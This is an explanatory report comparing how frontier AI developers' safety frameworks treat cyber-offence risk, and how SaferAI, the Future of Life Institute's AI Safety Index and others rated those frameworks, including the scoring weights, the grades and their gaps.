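# External critiques and ratings of how frontier AI frameworks treat cyber risk

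## What is a cyber threshold, and which frameworks had one?

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which a company that builds the most capable ("frontier") AI models explains how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from them. The usual risks are help with biological weapons, AI that automates AI research, and offensive hacking. A cyber threshold is a level of hacking ability, set in advance in the framework, at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. Some developers have set one, while others promised only to monitor hacking ability or left it out. Since 2023, rating organisations, watchdogs, researchers and public bodies have been judging those choices.

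METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, came up with the idea of a framework. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. The practice spread after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish their own frameworks. Four more signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not.

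The companies that signed did not agree on which risks belong in a framework. Eleven of the twelve on METR's list mention cyber risk, though mentioning a risk is not the same as having a threshold for it. This count includes Cohere, whose entry is about malware and insecure code. The exception is Naver, a South Korean internet company, whose entry covers loss of control and misuse, with biochemical weapons as the only example of misuse.

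### From test result to safeguard

In a frontier AI framework, a developer promises to take a specified action if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. The developer makes this promise before it knows the test result, when it has no finished product waiting to go on sale. For the promise to work, the developer has to name the ability, test for it, decide what result counts as crossing the threshold, and say which safeguard must then be in place.

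Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2025) shows the whole sequence, though for weapons of mass destruction rather than hacking. Its first threshold was a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic first did a quick check of whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one it had tested in full, which meant four times the effective compute (a measure that combines processing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements. If it was, Anthropic had to test the new model thoroughly and show that it was unlikely to reach the threshold.

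Unless Anthropic could show that a model was safely below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. It then had to have protections that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security good enough to keep non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

Hacking fits the same sequence less neatly. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' own industry body, compared its members' cyber thresholds in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) and found two recurring worries. One is that a model could give people with little expertise enough uplift, meaning ability beyond what other available tools already give them, to mount sophisticated attacks. The other is that a model could carry out an attack from start to finish without human intervention. Nearly every member also treats the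 discovery of zero-days, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about, as a sign of serious danger.

Developers test for these capabilities with capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking puzzles in a sealed environment; cyber ranges, which are imitation networks that a model has to work its way through; and controlled trials, which compare people working with and without the model. None is decisive on its own. A model may have seen published solutions to the puzzles during training, and a cyber range may have no defenders. The Forum advises judging from several kinds of evidence together, but concedes that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

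A developer could also base a threshold on something other than ability. Training compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, while estimated risk is closer to what people care about but much harder to get right. Most of the Forum's members chose ability as a workable compromise. Meta, which makes the Llama models, chose outcomes instead. It describes disasters, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, and assesses how far its model would uniquely enable them. Meta has said it will stop development if a model reaches its critical level and the company cannot reduce the risk.

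OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyber operations, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. It reaches "Critical" if, among other possibilities, it can find and build working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help. According to the passages METR quotes, OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, while a Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

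### One model under four policies

Suppose a company has just trained a model, which we will call Heron. Testers put it on a practice network like a medium-sized firm's, with up-to-date software and ordinary defences, and give it no help. Heron takes over the whole network in six runs out of ten. What the company must do next depends on how its framework treats cyber offence, and there are four possibilities.

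OpenAI's High threshold is tied to safeguards. If OpenAI had trained Heron and judged that the model's score of six in ten amounted to automating operations against reasonably hardened targets, it could not release the model until its protections were good enough. OpenAI makes that judgement itself, so whether the duty applies depends on how the company interprets its own test.

If a threshold has discretionary safeguards, the company must recognise when Heron has crossed it, but its managers decide how to respond. They might add filters, restrict access to vetted customers, or do nothing because they judge that the benefits to defenders outweigh the danger. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is somewhat like this for the risks it covers. For each threshold, Anthropic listed its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it said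 it could not commit to following alone.

In a monitored category, the company studies hacking ability, but no result triggers a required response. Anthropic introduced one, called Cyber Operations, in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). It committed to consulting experts, testing models and documenting any notable results, but left the threshold and the safeguards to a later version. The testing could happen before or after release, so the policy would have allowed Heron to be on sale for weeks before anyone ran the practice network.

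The omission means the company has no duty under its framework even to run the test. Many companies do more than their frameworks require, and this one may still run the test. It can also hold Heron back for reasons it never wrote down, but the framework contains no promise that outsiders can cite. The law may require a company to publish how it handles such risks, but that requirement is separate from the company's voluntary commitments.

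These categories are easy to mix up. Even the Frontier Model Forum printed Anthropic's description of Cyber Operations in a table of its members' cyber thresholds, accurate as of January 2026. The version of Anthropic's RSP then in force included that description in a list of abilities for which the threshold was "not clear at present". A reader of the table would conclude that Anthropic had a cyber threshold, but it did not have one according to the policy, which is the better authority.

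xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is a harder case to place. In its framework of 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) named two tests that bear on hacking: Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, and the cybersecurity questions in a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. It set numerical limits for other risks. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, for example, and must give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test of lying under pressure. For hacking there is no number.

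xAI's reasoning was that outside assessors had found its models to be below a human professional at realistic offensive tasks, so that it could rely for now on training them to refuse clearly criminal requests. (It also listed filters for questions about cyberterrorism.) There is a threshold of sorts inside that argument, namely the skill of a human professional. But xAI attached no duty to reaching it beyond a promise to reassess the risk in future releases, and that makes hacking a monitored category in all but name.

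### The frameworks by date

Anthropic has the longest record. In version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) named cyber threats as one kind of misuse that might bring a model under a general threshold for catastrophic misuse, with the cyber tests still to come. Anthropic added the monitored category in October 2024 and removed it in the February 2026 rewrite, whose table of thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not hacking. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no row for hacking either, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest version on a policy page last updated on 2 December 2026.

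The entries below for OpenAI, Google DeepMind (the Google lab that makes the Gemini models) and Meta give only the framework wording in force in January 2026.

| Framework | Date | Treatment of cyber offence | As given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 1.0 | September 2023 | Example under a general misuse threshold | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, RSP 2.0 | October 2024 | Monitored category | Anthropic |
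| Anthropic, RSP 2.1 and 2.2 | March and May 2025 | Monitored category | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, RSP 3.0 | February 2026 | No cyber row among the thresholds | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, RSP 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | No cyber row among the thresholds | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | In force January 2026 | Two thresholds, High and Critical | Frontier Model Forum |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | In force January 2026 | One threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1" | Frontier Model Forum |
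| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | In force January 2026 | Three harmful outcomes | Frontier Model Forum |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | In force December 2025 | Cyber weapons listed under malicious use | METR |
| xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 December 2025 | Cyber tests named, no cyber threshold | xAI |

The documents in the table do not all have the same legal standing. xAI wrote its December 2025 framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Anthropic calls the RSP voluntary and deals with that law's definitions in separate compliance frameworks, so it may have published something about cyber risk elsewhere even though the RSP has no row for it.

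### Four different complaints

Someone who objects to how a framework handles hacking may mean any of four things, and different evidence bears on each.

The simplest complaint about a framework is that it has no cyber threshold. Anyone can check this by reading the framework, as long as they don't mistake a monitored category for a threshold. The remaining question is whether the developer had a good reason to omit one.

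A second complaint is that the threshold is vague. Google DeepMind's depends on whether a model gives "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that words like "significant", "meaningful" and "material" require developers to use their own judgement. Two careful people could look at Heron's six runs out of ten and disagree about whether it had crossed such a threshold, and nobody could show that either was wrong.

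A threshold can also be clear but too high. A weaker Heron might fail against the well-kept practice network but get into almost any neglected one, such as a small hospital's or a town council's. It would not meet Meta's first cyber outcome, which concerns a fully patched corporate network with multi-factor login, no matter how many hospitals it could break into. Whether that is a fault in the threshold depends on how much damage attackers do with attacks that fall below it, which can't be determined from the framework's text.

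The last complaint is that the developer did not follow its own threshold. Checking this requires records that often only the company has, such as test dates, results and the safeguards in place at release. Anthropic (2026) reports on its page of policy updates that, in the RSP's first year, it finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval had run out. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this small lapse. The complaint also requires a promise to measure the conduct against. Even a monitored category can provide one, because the developer can fail to test or report, but a developer that left hacking out of its framework cannot break the framework on hacking, whatever its models do.

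## How does SaferAI score frameworks, and what did it find on cyber?

SaferAI, a non-profit based in France, rates AI developers on how they manage risk. Its fullest study is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), which covers twelve frameworks. The raters read only the frameworks, so they could judge whether a developer had set a cyber threshold and how clearly it was worded, but not whether the threshold was low enough or whether the developer kept to it.

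Anthropic's framework ranked first even though it had no cyber threshold, partly because of how the raters applied their criteria and partly because of the scoring weights.

### The ratings of 2024 and July 2025

SaferAI published its first ratings on 2 October 2024, scoring six companies from 0 to 5. The raters looked at each company's red teaming (deliberate attempts to find flaws in a model) and how it modelled threats and reduced risk. In the TIME magazine article *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, Chow (2024) reported that Anthropic led with 2.2, which SaferAI labelled "moderate". OpenAI and Google DeepMind got "weak", Meta and the French developer Mistral got "very weak", and xAI got zero because it had published almost nothing about risk. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said he wanted the ratings to fill a gap until governments made their own assessments.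 According to Chow, most of SaferAI's money came from Founders Pledge, a non-profit, and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

Thirteen days later Anthropic published version 2.0 of its RSP, which introduced the monitored category for hacking. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic called the new approach "more flexible and nuanced". SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score, but hacking does not seem to have been the reason. When Stelling and colleagues later listed the changes since version 1 that had lowered the score, they named weaker protection for model weights and vaguer plans for emergencies and pauses, but not the new category.

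By July 2025 SaferAI had a new test with 65 criteria and a percentage scale. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), 0% meant that a framework did not mention a principle and 100% meant exemplary treatment. MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) reports that Anthropic scored 35%, again the highest, and Meta scored 22%, up from 14% the year before. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes a rival index, summarised the findings as showing weak to very weak risk management at all twelve companies.

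Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in July 2025 than in October 2024. Anthropic appears to have dropped nine percentage points, from 44% (2.2 out of 5) to 35%. Some of that drop may come from a change in SaferAI's method. In 2024 it counted everything a company had published, including research papers and model reports, but in 2025 it counted only the framework.

### How the scoring works

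The December 2025 study uses the same 65 criteria, which Stelling and colleagues took from an earlier proposal for managing frontier AI risk. That proposal adapts practices from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Three of the study's six authors also helped write it, so SaferAI is largely grading developers against its own idea of good practice. Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in a field this young. They revised the study's text in 2026 but did not rescore Anthropic's newer framework.

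They sorted the criteria into four dimensions and gave each a quarter of the overall score:

- Risk identification: which dangers the framework covers, how the developer looks for unknown ones, and how it traces the route from a model's ability to actual harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk the developer will accept, and which thresholds and safeguards follow from that.
- Risk treatment: the safeguards themselves, and the testing and monitoring that go with them.
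- Risk governance: who decides, who can object, and who checks.

Cyber thresholds fall under analysis and evaluation. Ideally, in SaferAI's view, a developer would first state its risk tolerance, meaning the most harm it will accept and how likely that harm may be. The study's glossary gives the example of less than a 1% chance of more than $500 million in damage per year. The developer would then set a capability threshold (SaferAI calls this a threshold on a "Key Risk Indicator") that marks when a model might exceed this tolerance. It would pair the threshold with a standard that its safeguards must meet, such as letting fewer than 1% of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) succeed. Finally, it would explain why that standard keeps the risk within the tolerance, and promise to stop if it could not meet the standard.

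The raters used a checklist for each criterion and gave each framework a mark of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A bare mention earns 10%, a partial treatment 25%, and a moderately detailed one with important gaps 50%. Firm promises earn more than statements that a company "may consider" something. One researcher first scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the marks for consistency. The raters gave 780 marks across twelve frameworks and 65 criteria, and published a reason for each one, usually with the passages they relied on and a suggested improvement.

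The study's main strength is that readers can look up the sentence behind any mark they doubt, and there are some good reasons to do so for the cyber marks.

### The overall results

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, at 24%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA 16% each, the coding start-up Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%.

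SaferAI also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the highest score any developer received on each criterion and combining those scores with the usual weights. The ceiling is 54%, which is what a developer would score if it copied the best available passage for every criterion. SaferAI concludes that most companies could do much better without inventing anything.

Companies have less to copy from each other on thresholds. The peer ceiling for analysis and evaluation is 39%, the lowest of the four dimensions. For the criteria on capability thresholds it is 38%, which is what the best existing thresholds would score together. The ceiling for governance is 75%. The authors think this may be because companies can adopt risk committees and audits from older industries, while methods for measuring AI risk may still have to be invented.

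### What the raters wrote about hacking

No criterion is about cyber alone. Hacking comes up inside criteria that cover every risk at once, and the marks for six of the developers on the most relevant ones look like this:

| Developer | Risks covered | Exclusions justified | Risk tolerance in words | Thresholds in words | Thresholds in numbers | Cyber threshold in the scored framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
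| Anthropic | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 25% | None (monitored category) |
| OpenAI | 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | Two |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 10% | 10% | 25% | 10% | One |
| Meta | 25% | 10% | 75% | 50% | 0% | Three harmful outcomes |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% | One |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 50% | 25% | 10% | None (tests named) |

SaferAI gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same marks for thresholds stated in words and for those stated in numbers, although OpenAI had two cyber thresholds and Anthropic had none. Amazon and Google DeepMind each had one cyber threshold but got half of Anthropic's mark for thresholds stated in words. These marks are therefore a poor guide to a framework's cyber thresholds.

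On coverage, SaferAI expects a framework to address hacking, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, automated AI research and loss of control. The raters noted that Anthropic monitored cyber capabilities "to a lesser extent" than its main risks, but the omissions they penalized were manipulation and loss of control. Amazon, which has a full cyber threshold, also lost marks over manipulation and loss of control and scored only 25%. Setting a threshold for hacking, rather than only monitoring it, seems to have made little difference to the coverage score.

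SaferAI directly criticised Anthropic's treatment of hacking when it assessed companies' reasons for leaving risks out. Anthropic had said in version 2.2 of its RSP that stronger safeguards might be unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same capabilities. SaferAI partly accepted this reason but wanted more detail. It expects reasons to be based on published research, the company's own threat modelling (if the company is open about it), or the judgement of named outside experts.

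SaferAI's summary of Anthropic's strengths and weaknesses is harsher. It calls Anthropic "particularly weak" on why it prioritised some risks over others, and gives cyber operations as the example. The summary lists this as a weakness relative to other companies, which is odd because Anthropic's 25% ties with G42 for second place among the twelve, behind only OpenAI. Amazon and xAI scored zero because they gave no reason for the risks they left out. It would be fairer to say that Anthropic gave little justification, since most of its competitors gave none at all.

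As an example of a risk tolerance, SaferAI suggests that a developer could state the largest economic loss it would accept from cyberattacks. Meta scored highest on risk tolerance, at 75%, because it named the disasters it was trying to prevent, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. xAI scored 50% for putting figures on the worst kinds of misuse, which it set at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. It gave no probability threshold for such an event beyond "non-trivial".

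OpenAI defined severe harm on a much larger scale, as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also gave no acceptable probability. Google DeepMind got 10% because it referred to "severe harm" without defining it. Anthropic and Amazon did not explicitly state a risk tolerance, so the raters inferred one from their capability thresholds and gave each company 25%. The raters' example for Anthropic was its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They did not mention that Anthropic had no hacking threshold from which to infer a tolerance.

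To fully meet the thresholds criterion, a framework needs at least one threshold for each risk, precise enough to give a clear signal and tied to the tests that the developer runs. A model crosses Amazon's cyber threshold if it gives "material uplift" to a moderately skilled attacker, someone with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, in finding valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation. The raters wanted Amazon to set more than one level of severity. They found Google DeepMind's "sufficient uplift" too vague and also wanted a higher level.

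Neither Amazon nor Google DeepMind says how much uplift is enough. SaferAI still gave Amazon 25% on quantitative thresholds and Google DeepMind 10%, because Amazon described controlled trials that could measure uplift. That distinction is defensible, but it gives Amazon credit for a way to measure uplift when Amazon has not said what result would count.

SaferAI scored xAI's August 2025 framework. By then xAI had already removed the capability thresholds that appeared in its earlier draft. Like the December version, the August framework named two hacking tests but set no pass mark for either. SaferAI asked for thresholds on all the tests xAI used, which would include these two, but it singled out nuclear and radiological weapons as the gaps.

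### What happened to Anthropic's missing threshold

In its published reasoning on Anthropic's thresholds, SaferAI does not mention that Anthropic has no threshold for hacking. It begins by stating that "For each risk domain, two qualitative KRIs [Key Risk Indicators] are defined". It then asks for more precise definitions, a clearer link to tests, separate thresholds for different kinds of weapon, and a better explanation of one check on automated research.

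The quotations supporting the mark include Anthropic's description of Cyber Operations as the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyberattacks. The raters may therefore have counted this description as a threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum did in its own table.

SaferAI may instead have meant that Anthropic had two thresholds for each risk that had any, and that hacking had none. This reading fits the number two better, since Cyber Operations had only one line of description. But under this reading, a developer could protect its score by moving a difficult risk from its main table to a watch list. SaferAI's reasoning does not settle which reading is right. Either way, SaferAI gave Anthropic 50% on a criterion that requires a threshold for each risk, and did not mark it down for lacking one on hacking.

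The criteria for safeguards do not make up for this. A developer must describe security and misuse protections for each threshold it has set, so if it has no cyber threshold, it has no hacking protections to describe and raters have no gap to find. A developer that adds a cyber threshold must also specify matching safeguards, and may lose marks if it does this badly.

Google DeepMind's framework pairs its cyber threshold with the second security level on a scale from RAND, a research institute. Google DeepMind argues that automated defences and other adaptations would reduce the effect of a stolen model, so the benefit of stricter security would not outweigh the harm to innovation. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 75% for describing its security levels in words and praised it for giving reasons, but did not assess whether defenders would adapt quickly enough.

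### How much could a missing threshold have cost?

Suppose the raters had marked Anthropic down. The published weights put a limit on the damage. Describing thresholds in words and putting numbers on them are separate criteria with equal weight. Each makes up 45% of the group on capability thresholds. That group makes up 30% of the part on putting a risk tolerance into practice, which is 65% of analysis and evaluation, which is 25% of the total:

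0.45 × 0.30 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.0219

Each criterion is therefore worth about 2.2 points out of 100, and the two together about 4.4. A developer would lose all 4.4 points over hacking only if it would otherwise have earned full marks on both criteria and the rater gave it no credit for its thresholds on any other risk. If hacking were one of four equally weighted risks, the developer would lose 1.1 points.

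A strict rater might also take marks off for risk tolerance, if the company's tolerance exists only by implication from its thresholds. That criterion is worth another 2.3 points. For Anthropic, which did not have full marks on any of the three, the most it could have lost is smaller:

| Criterion | Worth in the overall score | Anthropic's mark | Most Anthropic could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds in words | 2.2 points | 50% | 1.1 points |
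| Thresholds in numbers | 2.2 points | 25% | 0.5 points |
| Risk tolerance in words | 2.3 points | 25% | 0.6 points |
| All three | 6.7 points | | 2.2 points |

The top two scores were close enough that this might have changed the ranking. The individual marks in the appendix add up to 34.5% for Anthropic and 33.4% for OpenAI, a lead of 1.1 points. If the raters had moved Anthropic down one step on both threshold criteria, from 50% to 25% and from 25% to 10%, it would have lost 0.9 points and stayed just ahead. With zeros on both, it would have lost 1.6 points and OpenAI would have ranked first. But zeros would be hard to defend, since Anthropic did have detailed thresholds for weapons and automated research.

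Anthropic leads OpenAI overall because it is far ahead on governance (49% to 35%) and slightly ahead on risk treatment. The governance gap alone is worth 3.4 points in the overall score. OpenAI scores higher on risk identification (32% to 26%) and on analysis and evaluation (28% to 21%), the two dimensions in which the choice of risks and thresholds counts.

Some individual criteria add more to a company's score than a cyber threshold does. SaferAI gave Anthropic 75% on one criterion for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside its board of directors that it consults on changes to the policy. That adds 1.9 points to Anthropic's total, while OpenAI got nothing on the same criterion. Anthropic gets another 1.25 points for repeating its tests on a fixed schedule, and OpenAI again gets none. OpenAI makes up part of the difference by having a board committee on safety. A company without a cyber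 threshold can therefore rank first by being better organised, as long as its competitors are also far from full marks.

SaferAI's overall score is reasonable evidence of how fully a company has written down its procedures, but very weak evidence of whether those procedures apply to hacking. Many of them apply only to risks that have a threshold. Anthropic had no threshold for hacking, so its process for declaring a threshold crossed and requiring stronger safeguards did not cover it. SaferAI's weighting is still defensible, because a company with a good testing schedule, a risk officer and outside reviewers is better placed to add a new threshold when it needs one, and a company without them may not act on the thresholds it has. A general rating of risk management also has to spread its marks widely, so no single risk should be expected to decide the result.

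### What the scores leave out

SaferAI acknowledges that its method has limits. The most important one for cyber is that it scores whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. SaferAI gives the example of a developer that earns a high mark for defining capability thresholds but sets them too high to detect dangerous abilities before release.

The scores also don't measure whether companies keep their promises. xAI committed in its framework to share its models' test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that reports them. Conversely, a company with careful internal practices will score badly if its framework is short. The paper defends its approach by arguing that companies ought to document these practices publicly. That is fair for a study of accountability, but it means the scores don't estimate how dangerous any company's models are.

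The scores are also out of date. Anthropic's scores are based on version 2.2 of its RSP, from May 2025. The raters chose it over Anthropic's December 2025 compliance framework because they considered the RSP more comprehensive, so the scores don't reflect anything in the compliance framework about hacking. Version 3.0 of the RSP came out too late to be included.

The scores also depend on judgement. SaferAI acknowledges that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%, and says its raters discussed the marks until few disagreements remained. The published marks therefore do not show how far apart the raters were at the start. Anthropic's score fell from 35% in July to 34% in December, although it had published no new version of its RSP in between, probably because the raters adjusted some marks for consistency. That change is about as large as Anthropic's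 lead over OpenAI, so it would be unwise to read much into who came first.

The study's written summaries do not always match its marks. It lists among Meta's strengths risk thresholds that are "more clearly quantitatively defined" than other companies', yet gives Meta 0% for setting thresholds in numbers. AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute also rank the companies differently, both placing Google DeepMind above Meta. The study attributes this difference to its own narrower focus on written commitments.

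SaferAI also has a conflict of interest, which it discloses several times, because it helped write G42's framework. A company can be expected to score well when its rater helped draft its policy, and G42 came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. It got 90% for its management risk committee, external audits and descriptions of security levels, the highest mark on each. Without those three marks, the peer ceiling would be about 1.5 points lower. They don't affect the comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI, and G42's mark for thresholds in words was an unremarkable 25%.

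## What do the AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch grades say about cyber?

Neither the AI Safety Index nor AI Lab Watch grades cyber separately. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from new technology, publishes the Index, and Zach Stein-Perlman runs the AI Lab Watch website. Both look at what companies have done as well as what they have promised, whereas SaferAI read only the promises in their frameworks. The Institute also publishes the evidence it gives its graders, and a reader can learn more about hacking from that evidence than from the grades.

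### How the Index works

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies. Staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Most of the evidence came from public documents such as system cards (also called model cards). The Institute also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026.

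Seven outside experts, mostly machine learning professors and AI governance specialists, then gave each company one letter grade per domain on the US scale, where an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0. Not every expert graded every domain. The Institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get an overall score.

The domains therefore count equally, but each expert decided how much each indicator mattered within a domain. The individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight any expert gave to hacking. None of the seven experts lists computer security as a field in the biographies the Institute publishes.

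Hacking appears mainly in two places. One of the six risk-assessment indicators covers whether the company tested its model for dangerous abilities, and the evidence sheet for that indicator includes hacking as one of five groups of tests. In the safety frameworks domain, the sheets list the risks that each framework covers and the thresholds it sets. Each domain gets a single letter grade, so thorough testing for biological risks can offset weak testing for hacking without the grade showing it.

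The survey also asks whether the company, before release, trained a version of its model to excel at dangerous tasks such as cyberattacks, to gauge the worst case. OpenAI said it had not done so for GPT-5.5. It thought it was enough to test a version that does not refuse requests, because it keeps the model's weights private. It had done the extra training, for both biology and hacking, with gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download.

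### The editions of 2024 and 2025

The first edition of the AI Safety Index, in late 2024, graded six companies on 42 indicators. According to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, Anthropic came first with a C overall but got a D+ for its safety framework.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) covered seven companies by summer 2025 and found that only three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive testing for abilities linked to large-scale biological or cyber risks. Because this finding combines biological and cyber testing, it does not show how good any company's cyber tests were. One reviewer doubted the tests in general because companies rarely explained how a given experiment related to the risk it was supposed to measure.

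Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C for their frameworks that summer, although OpenAI's had two cyber thresholds and Anthropic's only listed cyber as a category to monitor. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each got a D+.

The winter edition, published in December 2025, covered eight companies. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that few of the letter grades were above a C. According to the evidence sheets, Anthropic's thresholds covered weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. The Future of Life Institute's winter *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited Meta with the only thresholds based on outcomes but criticized it for setting the trigger for safeguards too high. xAI had added numerical thresholds, but the Institute objected that these covered few risks and that xAI did not say what would happen if a model crossed one.

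Hacking was prominent in the press release for that edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. The Institute's president, Max Tegmark, mentioned the "recent uproar over AI-powered hacking", and the Institute cited a large cyber-espionage campaign run with AI as an example of a threat that had become real. However, the grades don't show which companies were handling that threat well.

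### What the panel saw in summer 2026

The evidence sheets for the July 2026 edition record what each company concluded about its main model's hacking ability. The two right-hand columns give the panel's grades for the whole domain, not for cyber alone.

| Company and model | Company's conclusion on hacking | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | No decision under the RSP; about as capable as the previous model | C+ | B- |
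| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | High, but below Critical | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Past the early-warning mark, below the threshold | C+ | C |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Moderate risk | D+ | C- |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | No risk level given; well below human professionals | D- | D |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | One benchmark score, not offered as risk assessment | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | Nothing reported | F | D- |
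| DeepSeek, V4 | Nothing reported | F | F |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | Nothing reported | F | F |

The low grades for risk assessment give some information about cyber, because the four companies with an F reported no assessment of hacking risk and xAI, with a D-, reported two benchmarks. The top grades don't show how companies differed on cyber. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+, even though OpenAI had declared its model past a cyber threshold, Google DeepMind had put its model just short of one, and Anthropic had no cyber threshold in its RSP to apply.

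Anthropic had nonetheless tested Opus 4.7 for hacking. The model solved 96% of 35 capture-the-flag challenges, a score so high that this kind of test can no longer distinguish between the best models. Anthropic also had it try to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested it in a simulated attack on a company network. The evidence sheet lists the RSP decision as "not applicable" because the RSP did not require one.

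Opus 4.7, the model described in Anthropic's cyber entry, was also not the company's best at hacking. In the introduction to the same edition, the Future of Life Institute says that Mythos, a more capable model that had alarmed people and whose release Anthropic restricted, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Opus 4.7 did far worse on the Firefox test, and Anthropic had experimented during its training with ways to reduce its hacking ability.

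The sheets also suggest that companies put more effort into biology than into hacking. No company ran a controlled trial of human uplift on the model under review, and the earlier trials described for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were about biology. Anthropic and OpenAI paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, but those programmes covered biological questions. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on how much uplift a model gives an attacker, so the lack of cyber trials leaves a large gap in the evidence.

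### Two Anthropic documents, one grade

The evidence sheets state twice that Anthropic's RSP does not cover cyber offence, a point that SaferAI's written reasoning missed. They also list a second Anthropic document, the Frontier Compliance Framework of March 2026, which does cover it. That framework has two levels for hacking, one for "meaningful assistance" and one for completely autonomous cyber operations.

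The panel gave Anthropic a B- for the two documents together, the highest grade for any framework and up from a C a year earlier. Between the two grades, Anthropic removed hacking from the RSP and published cyber tiers elsewhere, so the higher grade does not mean the panel approved of the removal. The reviewers praised the detail of Anthropic's definitions and thresholds, and its plan to have an outside party check whether it follows its own procedures. In their published recommendations, they asked Anthropic for numerical thresholds but did not ask it to put hacking back into the RSP. One panellist, though, complained of an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" across the industry, with no discussion of how companies chose their risks.

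The panel saw xAI's August 2025 framework, which the company had replaced in December, but the two versions hardly differ on hacking.

The reviewers' strongest criticism was about pausing. Anthropic had once promised to stop unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough, but now promised only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors did. One reviewer said this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their commitments too. The Future of Life Institute quotes panellist Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, on the edition's web page as saying that companies now plan to release new systems even when that is demonstrably unsafe.

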